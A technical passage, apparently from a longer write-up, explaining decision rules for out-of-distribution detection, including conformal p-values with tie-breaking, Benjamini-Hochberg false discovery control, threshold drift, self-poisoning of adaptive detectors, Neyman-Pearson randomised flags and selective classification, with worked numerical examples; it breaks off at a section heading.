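The guarantees for these cutoffs hold only if the developer chooses α in advance. Bates and colleagues also give a correction that covers every α at once, so a developer can look at the scores before choosing. It uses a list of *n* upper limits, set so that when *n* uniform random numbers are drawn and sorted, every number is below its own limit in 90% of draws. The correction replaces a *p* of *i*/(*n* + 1) with the *i*-th limit. For 90% of calibration sets, the corrected p-values are valid at every cutoff.

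Many lists of limits would work, but the best are tight for small p-values, where decisions are made. Bates and colleagues derive one list from an inequality by Simes. With 1,000 calibration inputs, it raises the smallest *p* from 0.001 to 0.0046, and raises 0.025 to about 0.038. A better-known bound adds the same amount to every *p* and raises the smallest to about 0.04 by their formula, although their text gives a figure above 0.1. Bates and colleagues recommend a third list, found by simulation, which is as tight as the Simes list for very small p-values and tighter for moderate ones.

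### Tied scores

Neighbour counts often tie. In the invented example, 80% of ID inputs share the top category of three or more neighbours. Suppose a calibration set of 99 inputs closely matches that example, with 2 inputs having no neighbours, 6 having one, 12 having two and 79 having three or more.

| Neighbours of the new input | Calibration inputs at least as extreme | *p* | Flag at α = 0.05 |
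|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 1 | 8 | 0.09 | No |
| 2 | 20 | 0.21 | No |
| 3 or more | 99 | 1 | No |

The rule flags only inputs without neighbours, so its false alarm rate is 2%, although the developer would accept 5%. The bound still holds, but the rule is conservative. In the proof, a group of tied members either all count as extreme or none do, so there are often fewer than *K* extreme members.

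Random tie-breaking removes the gap. The new input gets a random place among the calibration inputs that tie with it:

*p* = (number scoring strictly higher + random place) / (*n* + 1).

If the new input has one neighbour, two calibration inputs score higher and six tie with it. Its place among the seven tied inputs is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 7, so *p* is equally likely to be 0.03, 0.04 and so on up to 0.09. The rule flags the input if *p* is 0.05 or less, which happens with probability 3/7, or about 43%. The rule always flags inputs without neighbours, because their *p* is at most 0.03.

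With this calibration set, the false alarm rate is 2% + 43% of 6%, or about 4.6%. Averaged over all calibration sets, it is exactly 5%, because breaking ties at random always leaves exactly *K* extreme members. The rule is now a randomised flag, so it also misses fewer OOD inputs, but it may flag an input on one run and accept it on the next.

### Flagging many inputs at once

A bank that checks a million transactions at an α of 5% can expect about 50,000 false alarms even if no transaction is fraudulent. Its investigators care more about the share of alarms that are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flagged inputs that are ID, counting the share as zero when there are no flags.

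Benjamini and Hochberg published a procedure in 1995 that controls the FDR for a batch of *m* inputs. A cutoff of *t* on the p-values produces at most about *mt* false alarms. If the cutoff flags *r* inputs, the share of false alarms among them is at most about *mt*/*r*, which is within the target α if *t* is at most *r*α/*m*. The procedure therefore sorts the p-values, finds the largest *r* for which the *r*-th smallest is at most *r*α/*m*, and flags the inputs with the *r* smallest p-values.

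Suppose a batch of ten inputs has these p-values, and the target FDR is 20%.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Limit | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure flags four inputs. If the other nine p-values in the batch were all above 0.2, the input with a *p* of 0.07 would not be flagged, because its limit would be 0.02. The procedure is deterministic and applies one cutoff to the whole batch, but the cutoff depends on the batch, so the same score can be flagged in one batch and not in another.

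This makes the cutoff depend on how common OOD inputs are. If a batch contains no OOD inputs, every flag is false, so the FDR is the probability of raising any flag. At a target FDR of 10%, the procedure flags nothing in at least 90% of such batches, on average over calibration sets. A fixed 5% cutoff would flag about 50 of every 1,000 inputs in such a batch. But if half of the inputs are OOD and 90% of those get very low p-values, the procedure's cutoff is also near 5%.

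The procedure also needs a large calibration set. With 99 calibration inputs, no *p* can be below 0.01. In a batch of 1,000 inputs with a target false discovery rate of 10%, the limit on *p* first reaches 0.01 at the hundredth rank, so the procedure flags either at least 100 inputs or none.

Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values of new inputs dependent. If the set happens to contain too few high scores, all the p-values are too low. The correlation between the p-values of any two ID inputs is 1/(*n* + 2), which is small, but its effect adds up over a large batch. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence invalidates Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values to test whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a nominal 5% test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time. They also prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg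 procedure still controls the FDR, because it remains valid under this kind of positive dependence. The FDR is at most α times the share of ID inputs in the batch, again on average over calibration sets.

They tested the procedure on public datasets with a target FDR of 20% and batches in which 10% of inputs were OOD. The detector was an isolation forest, which scores an input by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest of the data. They used Storey's refinement, which estimates the share of ID inputs and loosens the cutoff accordingly. Each cell gives the result first with ordinary p-values, then with p-values corrected to be valid for 90% of calibration sets.

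| Data | Average FDR | FDR exceeded in 10% of repeats | OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle sensors | 19.6%, 16.3% | 22.8%, 19.8% | 98.1%, 98.0% |
| Credit card fraud | 19.1%, 16.2% | 22.8%, 20.2% | 67.9%, 61.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 20.2%, 5.2% | 26.6%, 17.3% | 41.7%, 9.6% |
| Images of objects | 2.5%, 0.1% | 4.8%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Ordinary p-values keep the FDR close to or below the target on average, but an unlucky calibration set can push the FDR well above it. The correction mostly prevents this. On the shuttle data, the corrected version detects almost as many OOD inputs as the ordinary one, but on the digits it misses more than three-quarters of those the ordinary version caught. In the last row, the score is so poor that neither version detects any OOD inputs.

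Ma, Zou and Liu (2024), in *A Provable Decision Rule for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that researchers have concentrated on scores and neglected the decision rule that uses them. They propose a generalised Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (g-BH), prove that it controls the FDR at a chosen level, and report that it beats the usual fixed threshold on several benchmarks. They also prove that its false positive rate converges to zero if the data follow a tailed generalised Gaussian distribution. Developers would have to check that assumption for their own data, whereas the bound for conformal p-values needs no assumption about the distribution's shape.

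Sorting p-values does not change how the score ranks inputs, so any advantage of an FDR procedure over a fixed threshold comes from where it puts the cutoff. The procedure also needs a batch of p-values, which a hospital that must assess each X-ray as it arrives does not have unless it waits for more X-rays.

### Four thresholds at once

Combining several scores creates a multiple-testing problem even for a single input. In *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026) describe a chest X-ray system that computes four OOD scores for each image. The network has 15 outputs, one for each possible finding, and three of the scores come from these outputs: the highest probability, the average entropy, and an "energy" that is higher when all the outputs are low. The fourth is a Mahalanobis distance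 between the image's features and the average features of ID images. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 400 ID images, and the system rejects an X-ray if any score passes its threshold.

The combined false alarm rate depends on how far the four sets of false alarms overlap.

| Overlap among the four scores | Combined false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| All four flag the same ID images | 5% |
| The four are independent | 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% |
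| No ID image triggers more than one score | 4 × 5% = 20% |

The combined rate can be anywhere from 5%, the rate at which each score flags on its own, to 20%, the sum of those rates.

Almughamisi and colleagues measured 14 false alarms in 400 ID images, or 3.5%, which is below the minimum. This is probably chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 6% and the four thresholds are themselves estimates from only 400 images. The result does rule out a rate near 18.5%, so the scores' false alarms must overlap heavily, as expected when three of the scores use the same outputs. However, the test and calibration images came from the same validation data, which Almughamisi and colleagues had also used to select the network. ID images from another hospital might cause more false alarms, with less overlap between the scores.

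The system rejected all 400 OOD images, which were X-rays of limbs. A radiologist could easily tell these far-OOD images from chest X-rays, so the result doesn't show how the system would treat a chest X-ray with an unfamiliar disease. The extra scores do sometimes matter, since one foot X-ray passed the entropy check (0.26 against a threshold of 0.30) but failed the other three.

Two methods guarantee a combined rate of at most 5%. The simpler one is to set each of the four thresholds at 1.25%, which works however much they overlap. But the thresholds are stricter than necessary when they overlap heavily, and 1.25% of 400 images is only five.

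The other approach is to merge the scores first and then calibrate a single threshold. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) do this with two scores in *The Signal in the Noise*. Their detector uses a generative model to convert an image into values that should look like random noise if the image is ID. One score tests whether the values follow a normal distribution, and the other tests whether they are independent. They convert each score to its percentile among ID images and use the higher percentile as the merged score.

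With four scores, an X-ray at the 60th, 72nd, 88th and 97th percentiles would get a merged score of 97. The calibration images get merged scores in the same way, and the threshold is the value that 5% of those scores exceed. It would be 95 if the four scores always agreed and about 98.7 if they were independent, so setting it from the calibration data accounts for how much the scores agree. For the conformal proof to apply, the developer must compute the percentiles from separate ID data, so that the merged score is fixed before calibration.

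### What the bound does not cover

The bound applies only to false alarms. A detector that ignored its input and returned a random number would satisfy the bound and still miss 95% of OOD inputs. Bomatter and colleagues make the same point about their own method, in which a worse generative model should cause more misses but not more false alarms.

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use a conformal test to decide whether a language model has memorised a passage. The score is the probability that the model generates the passage, and the calibration set consists of similar passages that the model did not train on. If the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it, the model repeats familiar and unfamiliar passages equally well. The calibration scores are then as high as those of memorised passages, so the test would make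 no false claims of memorisation but would also miss every memorised passage. As Cooper and colleagues point out, a score below the threshold is not evidence against memorisation. Similarly, a *p* of 0.4 is not evidence that an input is ID unless the developer knows that OOD inputs rarely get such values.

The bound also fails when ID data drift, because new ID inputs are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this in 96 combinations of networks and datasets covering images, text and documents. Thresholds calibrated on training-time data for a 10% false alarm rate wrongly flagged 19.4% of later ID inputs. Recalibrating on held-out data from the later distribution brought the rate to 10.0%, so the excess false alarms came from drift rather than a fault in the method.

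The features changed in spread rather than in average. If ID scores follow a normal distribution, a 48% increase in their standard deviation raises a 10% false alarm rate to 19.4%. Correcting the average closed none of the gap, and correcting both the average and the spread, with full knowledge of the new data, closed about 75% of it.

*ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values to certify computer-generated designs, refers to extensions for covariate shift. These extensions give more weight to calibration inputs of kinds that have become more common, so a developer has to know or estimate what has changed.

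Balachandran instead sets the threshold using the current stream of inputs, although some of them may be OOD. Suppose at most 5% of 1,000 inputs are OOD and the highest acceptable false alarm rate is 10%. At least 950 inputs are then ID, so flagging the 95 highest scores gives a false alarm rate of at most 95/950 = 10%, even if every flag is wrong. An upper limit on the share of OOD inputs is hard to find without labels, so Balachandran estimates one from the p-values and adds a margin for sampling error. In 1,695 tests with drift, the false alarm rate never exceeded 10% and averaged 4.2%. The method typically caught about two-thirds as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with full knowledge.

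Some loss of this kind is unavoidable without labels. Suppose 5% of a stream is OOD, and the OOD inputs look exactly like the most extreme tenth of ID inputs. A rule that flags a share κ of the OOD inputs must also flag a share κ of that extreme tenth, so it flags 0.05κ + 0.95 × 0.1κ = 0.145κ of the stream. Now suppose a second stream contains no OOD inputs, but its ID distribution has drifted to match the first stream exactly. The rule flags 0.145κ of this stream too, and every flag is a false alarm. Keeping false alarms to 10% therefore limits κ to at most 0.1/0.145, or 69%. This is a worst case, because most OOD inputs do not resemble the extremes of the ID data so closely.

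### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Responding to drift by adding the inputs that the detector accepts to the calibration set gradually removes the extreme ID inputs that the threshold depends on.

Suppose a rule flags the top 5% of ID inputs, and the developer replaces the calibration set with inputs that the rule accepted. The new set lacks the top 5%, so a threshold that accepts 95% of it accepts only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of all ID inputs, and the false alarm rate rises to 9.75%. After ten such replacements, the rate is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%, even though the ID data have not changed and no OOD input has appeared.

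Storing the inputs that look OOD and comparing new inputs with them, as the detector of Yang and colleagues does, can be worse. If OOD inputs arrive in bursts, many batches contain none, and a detector that always stores the most suspicious inputs will store unusual ID inputs from these batches. Similar ID inputs then get higher scores, so the detector stores more of them.

Balachandran describes this loop with an equation. Let ρ be the share of stored inputs that are really ID, and let *a* + *b*ρ be the probability that the next stored input is also ID. The store settles where this probability equals ρ, at ρ = *a*/(1 − *b*), provided this is below 1. With an *a* of 0.045, the store ends up 9% ID if *b* is 0.5, but 90% ID if *b* is 0.95. Measured values of *b* were close to 0.95. Balachandran attributes this to the practice of storing a fixed fraction of each batch, so a detector that could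 store nothing from a batch might be much less vulnerable.

In streams with bursts and at most 10% OOD inputs, ID inputs came to make up more than 90% of the store, and the average AUROC fell by 0.163 compared with the same detector without a store. Balachandran repeated the test with new random seeds and found a smaller fall of 0.114. For detectors that stored accepted inputs as examples of ID data, AUROC fell by only about 0.03. These results come from one researcher's preprint. Yang and colleagues reported improvements from their store on standard benchmarks, where OOD inputs are far more common than in most real streams.

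The remedy is to test each candidate for storage against a fixed set of ID data. Balachandran does this with e-values, non-negative numbers whose average for ID inputs is at most 1. The probability that an ID input has an e-value of 10 or more is therefore at most 10%. Stored inputs don't affect the test, so earlier mistakes cannot make later ones more likely. The share of ID inputs in the store never rose above 11.1%, and the average false alarm rate was 5.6%, below the limit of 10%.

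However, the protected store did not improve detection. The safe detector ranks inputs by its original score, so the store doesn't change its AUROC, and using the store to flag more inputs didn't help at a fixed false alarm rate. Even adding thousands of correctly labelled ID inputs to a detector's memory changed the AUROC by less than 0.005. For the networks in these tests, detection would have been almost as good if a developer had frozen the detector's memory and updated only the threshold.

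## Rules that flag at random on the boundary

The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the rule that misses the fewest OOD inputs while keeping the false alarm rate within a set limit. The rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how common an input is among OOD inputs divided by how common it is among ID inputs. It flags every input whose ratio is above a threshold and none whose ratio is below it. If an input's ratio equals the threshold, the rule flags it at random, with a probability that brings the false alarm rate exactly to the limit.

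The table applies the lemma to the invented example of neighbour counts, with a false alarm limit of 5%.

| Neighbours within *r* | Likelihood ratio | Share flagged | Added to false alarm rate | Added to OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% / 2% = 20 | All | 2 points | 40 points |
| 1 | 30% / 6% = 5 | Half | 3 points | 15 points |
| 2 | 15% / 12% = 1.25 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or more | 15% / 80% = 0.19 | None | 0 | 0 |

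The coin-toss rule mentioned earlier flags at random on the boundary. Flagging only the inputs with no neighbours has a false-alarm rate of 2% and catches 40% of OOD inputs. Adding the coin toss raises these figures to 5% and 55%.

No other rule within the 5% limit on false alarms catches more OOD inputs. A different rule would have to stop flagging some inputs with a ratio of 5 or more, start flagging some with a ratio of 5 or less, or both. Each percentage point it removes from the false alarm rate lowers the share of OOD inputs caught by at least five points, and each point it adds raises that share by at most five. It can't add more false alarms than it removes, because the first rule already uses the whole 5%, so it can't catch more OOD inputs overall. The same argument works for any threshold.

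Průša and Franc (2024), in *Constrained Binary Decision Making*, state the lemma in reverse. They limit the miss rate, which is the share of OOD inputs that the rule accepts, and minimise the false alarm rate. If the miss rate in the example may be at most 20%, the best rule accepts all inputs with three or more neighbours, which adds 15 percentage points to the miss rate, and a random third of those with two, which adds the other 5. Its false alarm rate is 16%. Without the random choice, the rule would have to flag every input with two neighbours, and its false alarm rate would be 20%.

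In practice, nobody knows the likelihood ratio exactly because it depends on the OOD distribution. A neighbour count can replace it only if the two rank inputs in the same order, as they do in this example. If many OOD inputs were forgeries that closely copied training examples, the ratio could also be high for inputs with very many neighbours, and no single limit on the count would be best.

### Rejecting likely mistakes as well

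The lemma covers only OOD inputs, but a classifier also makes mistakes on ID inputs, and a user may want it to withhold those answers too. In *SCOD* (short for "selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data"), Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) look for the best rule that does both.

Their rule must accept at least a share *t* of ID inputs. Within that limit, it should minimise

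(1 − *w*) × (error rate on accepted ID inputs) + *w* × (share of OOD inputs accepted),

where the developer chooses the weight *w* between 0 and 1. Let *r*(*x*) be the classification risk, which is the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong if *x* is an ID input, and let *g*(*x*) be the likelihood ratio. The best rule then follows in four steps:

1. The rule need not accept more than a share *t* of ID inputs. If it does, the developer can multiply all of its acceptance probabilities by the same factor. This leaves the error rate on accepted inputs unchanged and lets in fewer OOD inputs.
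2. With that share fixed, the error rate on accepted ID inputs is the total of *r*(*x*) over them, weighted by how common each input is, divided by *t*.
3. An input is *g*(*x*) times as common among OOD inputs as among ID inputs. The share of OOD inputs accepted is therefore the total of *g*(*x*) over the accepted ID inputs, with the same weights. (An input that never occurs in the ID data has an infinite ratio, and the rule always rejects it.)
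4. Adding the two parts and dividing by (1 − *w*)/*t* gives each accepted ID input a cost of *s*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + [*wt*/(1 − *w*)] × *g*(*x*).

The optimal way to accept a share *t* of ID inputs is to start with the lowest values of *s* and continue until the share reaches *t*. If accepting the whole last group of tied inputs would exceed *t*, the rule accepts only some of them, chosen at random. It is deterministic everywhere else. The score is linear in *r* and *g*, so the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs is a straight line on a graph of *r* against *g*. When *w* is 1, only the likelihood ratio matters, as in the lemma.

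In this invented example, *t* is 80% and *w* is 0.5, so *s* = *r* + 0.8*g*.

| Kind of input | Share of ID inputs | Share of OOD inputs | Risk *r* | Ratio *g* | Score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 60% | 6% | 2% | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Clear but slightly unusual | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 20% | 4% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| Very unusual | 10% | 85% | 20% | 8.5 | 7.00 |

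The rule accepts the first two kinds and half of the ambiguous inputs, chosen at random. The next table compares it with rules that fill the same quota using only one of the two quantities.

| Score | Error rate on accepted ID inputs | OOD inputs accepted | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio alone | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Classification risk alone | 5% | 96% | 51% |
| Linear combination | 9% | 13% | 11% |

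A rule based only on the likelihood ratio accepts all the ambiguous inputs because they look familiar. A rule based only on risk accepts the very unusual ones because the classifier does fairly well on the few that are ID. No deterministic rule in this example averages below 12%, so the last percentage point of reduction requires the random choice.

In their 2023 paper, Franc and colleagues replace the weight with a second limit. The rule must make as few errors as possible while accepting at least a given share of ID inputs and at most a given share of OOD inputs. The best score is again *r* plus a multiple of *g*, but inputs on the boundary may now need different acceptance probabilities. Suppose the rule in the example must accept at least 80% of ID inputs and at most 11% of OOD inputs. The best multiple is 4/3, which gives slightly unusual inputs and ambiguous inputs the same score. The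 rule accepts a third of the slightly unusual inputs and five-sixths of the ambiguous ones. Accepting two-thirds of each would also meet the 80% requirement, but it would accept 12% of OOD inputs. When there are finitely many kinds of input, linear programming can find these probabilities.

### How well the linear score works

Franc and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with known distributions, where they could calculate *r* and *g* exactly. The rule had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. With the likelihood ratio alone, 15.7% of accepted ID inputs were misclassified, compared with 13.3% for the best linear combination of the ratio and the risk. Risk alone could not meet both limits. The ratio alone and the combination had the same AUROC, 0.88, so comparing them by AUROC would not have shown the difference.

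The gains on real images in the 2023 paper were tiny. For a CIFAR-10 network that accepted 80% of ID images, the error rate on accepted images was 0.676% with softmax confidence, 0.665% with the *k*-th-neighbour distance and 0.652% with both. If the test had 9,000 ID images, as in *SCOD*, these rates correspond to about 49, 48 and 47 errors. The combination also had an advantage, because Franc and colleagues chose its weight using the same images they used to measure its performance. At each extreme of the weight, the combination reduces to one of the single scores, so it could hardly do worse than either.

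The gains in *SCOD* are much larger, mainly because it uses a better estimate of the likelihood ratio *g*. To estimate it, a developer collects unlabelled inputs from deployment, some of them OOD, and trains a model to tell them apart from known ID inputs. If the two samples are equally large and half of the deployment inputs are OOD, the odds that an input came from deployment are 0.5 + 0.5*g*. Even an input that never occurs in the OOD data has odds of 0.5, because the deployment sample also contains ID inputs. An ordinary logistic curve allows odds close to zero, so Franc and colleagues add a constant that sets a minimum. The model learns this constant from the data, and the constant also gives an estimate of the OOD share.

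The table shows their results for ImageNet. To get each figure, they average the error rate on accepted ID images with the share of OOD images accepted, then average the result over all possible shares of ID images accepted. Lower is better. SIRC, an earlier method, combines two scores by multiplying functions of them. Here it uses the same two estimates as the linear score.

| Score | SSB-Hard (near-OOD) | NINCO (near-OOD) | iNaturalist (far-OOD) | Textures (far-OOD) | OpenImage-O (far-OOD) |
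|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 17.5% | 13.6% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 14.3% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 13.2% | 15.7% |
| SIRC | 14.3% | 12.7% | 8.0% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Linear combination | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 6.5% |

The comparison with softmax confidence is somewhat unfair because the likelihood ratio model was trained on images from the same OOD dataset used to test it. A developer would have this advantage only if future OOD inputs resembled those already seen in deployment. SIRC is a fairer comparison because it had the same information. The linear score was clearly better than SIRC on all five datasets.

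The linear combination does not always do better than SIRC, however. With a CIFAR-100 network and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, SIRC scored 12.4% and the linear combination 13.1%. The proof guarantees that the linear score is best only when *r* and *g* are exact, and a different formula can work better when the estimates contain errors. Substituting an ordinary OOD score for the likelihood ratio can also make the results worse. On SSB-Hard, Franc and colleagues combined softmax confidence with ASH, a recent OOD score, and got 18.7%, which is worse than softmax confidence alone. The formula for the weight assumes that the second score is a likelihood ratio, but ASH is on a different scale.

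Every rule in these experiments uses a single threshold with no random choice, so the results are evidence for the linear score but don't test randomisation.

### A confidence threshold for each input

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached nearly the same rule independently. It rejects an input if

(1 − *a* − *b*) × (1 − confidence) + *b* × *g* > *a*,

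where confidence is the probability of the most likely class, and *a* and *b* are the costs of rejecting an ID input and accepting an OOD one. They describe this as ordinary confidence-based rejection with a different threshold for each input. With costs of 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the rule rejects an input with a ratio of 0 if the confidence is below 71%. For a ratio of 1, the confidence must be at least 86%, and for a ratio above 2, the rule rejects the input however confident the classifier is.

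Their "plug-in" estimators put estimates of confidence and the likelihood ratio into this formula. One version uses existing scores that need only ID data, and the other learns from a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, much as in *SCOD*.

The results again depend on the estimate of the ratio. On ImageNet, Narasimhan and colleagues tried two OOD scores that need only ID data. The first measures how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. With this score, the plug-in rule did better than all competing methods on five of eight OOD datasets and worse than plain softmax confidence on the other three. The second score measures the overall size of the features, and with it the plug-in rule did worse than softmax confidence on all eight. The difference must come from the scores, because the formula was the same both times.

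The version that learns from a mixture did well when the OOD images in the mixture were the same kind as those in the test. For a CIFAR-100 network tested on images of places, this version's risk was 0.199 when the mixture included images of places and 0.305 when it included random images from the internet. The version without OOD data had a risk of 0.318.

Narasimhan and colleagues limit the share of all inputs rejected, whereas Franc and colleagues limit the share of ID inputs rejected. A limit on all rejections suits an operator whose staff can review only a limited number of cases, but the resulting false alarm rate depends on how common OOD inputs are. In the neighbour-count example with 10% OOD inputs, a rule that may reject 10% of all inputs rejects every input with no neighbours and half of those with one, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%. If only 1% of inputs are OOD, the same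 limit allows a false alarm rate of 9.4%. The rule from Narasimhan and colleagues is also deterministic, so on a coarse score such as a count it would usually leave part of the limit unused.

### When a random choice gains nothing

An operator who knows the loss from each kind of error and wants only to minimise the total never needs to randomise. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of *m*. If an input has probability *p* of being OOD, flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and accepting it has an expected loss of *mp*. Flagging is therefore better if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *m*), and accepting is better if *p* is smaller. If *p* equals 1/(1 + *m*), flagging, accepting and tossing a coin all have the same expected loss. The operator can decide on each input separately, so a deterministic rule is always among the best. A limit on the false alarm rate would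 link the decisions, because flagging one input uses up some of the allowance for the rest.

In the 2023 paper, Franc and colleagues prove a version of this result that also counts the classifier's mistakes on ID inputs. If a share *q* of inputs is OOD, the best rule rejects an input when

*r* + (extra cost of answering an OOD input) × [*q*/(1 − *q*)] × *g* > cost of rejecting an ID input.

They also propose limits on error rates as an alternative, because costs are hard to state in practice and often have different units.

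In the neighbour-count example with 10% OOD inputs, the best rule flags inputs with ratios above 9/*m* if we ignore the classifier's own mistakes. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the rule flags only inputs with no neighbours, which have a ratio of 20. If a miss is 1.8 times as bad, inputs with one neighbour are exactly on the boundary.

| Rule, when a miss costs 1.8 | False alarms per 1,000 inputs | Misses per 1,000 inputs | Total cost |
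|---|---|---|---|
| Flag no neighbours | 18 | 60 | 126 |
| Flag no neighbours and half of those with one | 45 | 45 | 126 |
| Flag no neighbours or one | 72 | 30 | 126 |

At any other cost, one of the two deterministic rules has a lower expected cost than the coin toss. An operator who adopts the 5% rule must therefore have a reason to care about the limit itself, such as a contract or a regulation.

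Except in unusual cases, randomising is also unnecessary when scores are continuous, because the probability of scoring exactly at the threshold is zero. A *k*-th-neighbour distance has almost no ties, so a developer can set its threshold to give practically any false alarm rate. The invented example needs a coin toss only because so many inputs have the same count.

A rule does not have to choose at random among tied inputs. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, study classifiers that abstain on a fixed share of inputs and make as few errors as possible on the rest. They describe picking abstentions at random from a "plateau", a group of inputs tied at the threshold, but their theorem allows any subset of the right size. Their practical algorithm searches for the threshold that meets a target error rate with the fewest abstentions. It keeps tied inputs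 together, so it may abstain more often than the theory requires.

### Flagging with the probability of being OOD

The Neyman-Pearson rule randomises only at the threshold, where the false alarm limit determines the probability of flagging. Another randomised rule flags each input with a probability equal to its probability of being OOD. In the example with 10% OOD inputs, it would flag about 69% of inputs with no neighbours, 36% of those with one, 12% of those with two and 2% of the rest. This rule makes many unnecessary errors, even when the probabilities are calibrated.

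For an input with a probability *p* of being OOD, this rule raises a false alarm with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and misses with the same probability, so its total error probability is 2*p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 69%, the rule is wrong 43% of the time, whereas always flagging the input would be wrong 31% of the time. When *p* is 36%, the rule is wrong 46% of the time, compared with 36% for never flagging the input. The rule is worse than a cutoff at 50% for every *p* except 0, 50% and 100%.

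| Rule | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if the probability is above 50% | 2% | 60% | 7.8% |
| Flag with the probability of being OOD | 6.6% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| Neyman-Pearson rule with the same false alarm rate | 6.6% | 36.9% | 9.6% |

Flagging in proportion to the probability more than triples the false alarm rate of the cut at 50% and catches almost no additional OOD inputs. It also misses far more OOD inputs than the Neyman-Pearson rule does for the same number of false alarms, because nearly half of its false alarms are on inputs with two or more neighbours, which are rarely OOD.

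If the probabilities are calibrated, this rule flags 10% of inputs on average, so the number of flags is an unbiased estimate of the number of OOD inputs. The cut at 50% flags only 5.8%. However, adding up the probabilities also gives an unbiased estimate, with less random variation and without flagging anything.

### Different treatment of identical inputs

One objection to randomised flags is that they can treat identical inputs differently. If two patients' scans each have one neighbour within *r*, the 5% rule may send one scan to a specialist and let the model decide on the other. The hospital could not give either patient a medical reason for the difference. Audits also become harder, because rerunning the system may not reproduce its decision. People can also exploit the randomness by submitting the same input repeatedly. An input with a 50% chance of acceptance each time has an 87.5%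 chance of being accepted at least once in three attempts.

Flagging at random on the boundary lets the rule use the whole false alarm limit. Per 1,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD, the 5% rule catches 15 more OOD inputs than the 2% rule but raises 27 more false alarms. It also treats all inputs with one neighbour equally, in the sense that each has the same chance of being flagged, though this won't reassure a patient whose scan the system wrongly accepted.

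Unless the calibration set is large, the false alarm rate can still miss its target noticeably, as with random tie-breaking in conformal p-values. If the developer uses 99 calibration inputs to estimate the shares of ID inputs with no neighbours and with one neighbour, the standard error of the false alarm rate is about 1.8 percentage points, so a rate intended to be 5% could easily be 3% or 7%.

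The system can calculate the "random" choice from the input file itself, which makes decisions reproducible. Resubmitting an unchanged file would then give the same result, but a tiny edit would produce a new draw, and two patients with equally unusual scans could still get different results.

The coin toss is the best choice only among rules that use just the neighbour count, and it is usually better to break ties with additional information. Inputs with one neighbour within *r* differ in their distance to that neighbour. Suppose a distance cutoff that flags the farther half of these ID inputs also flags two-thirds of these OOD inputs. Breaking ties with this cutoff would keep the false alarm rate at 5% and catch 60% of all OOD inputs instead of 55%. The rule would also be deterministic, and the hospital could explain that it flagged one scan and not the other because the first was less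 like the training data.

Randomising therefore seems hard to justify for decisions about individual people if the detector can compute a finer score. It is easier to defend when an engineer only needs a manageable number of unusual images to inspect, since skipping an image does not harm it.

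## What happens to cases near the threshold

With a fixed training set, a hard rule gives identical inputs the same decision, but the training set is a random sample. An equally good sample from the same distribution would change whether some inputs near the threshold are flagged.

### Counting neighbours in another training sample

Suppose a rule flags inputs with fewer than five training neighbours within *r*. If the training points are independent draws, and each has a small chance of landing within *r* of a given input, the input's neighbour count roughly follows a Poisson distribution. With 10,000 training points and a 0.05% chance for each, the input has five neighbours on average. It has *j* neighbours with probability *e*^−5 × 5^*j* / *j*!, and adding these probabilities for *j* from 0 to 4 gives 44%, so the rule flags this input in 44% of training samples drawn from the same distribution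 and accepts it in the other 56%.

| Expected neighbours | Samples in which the rule flags the input | Chance that two samples disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 10% |
| 4 | 63% | 47% |
| 5 | 44% | 49% |
| 6 | 29% | 41% |
| 8 | 10% | 18% |
| 10 | 3% | 6% |

Whether a hard rule flags an input near the threshold can depend on which training sample the developer happens to collect. Across possible samples, the rule therefore behaves like a randomised flag with a probability that nobody chose. Once the developer has collected the data, every copy of the same input gets the same decision.

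More data narrows the affected zone. With ten times as many training points and a limit of 50 neighbours, the rule flags an input with 60 expected neighbours in about 8% of samples, compared with 29% for an input with 6 expected neighbours under the limit of 5. It still flags an input with exactly 50 expected neighbours in 48% of samples, so the decision on some inputs stays close to 50/50 however large the training set is.

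### Estimating how often a flag would change

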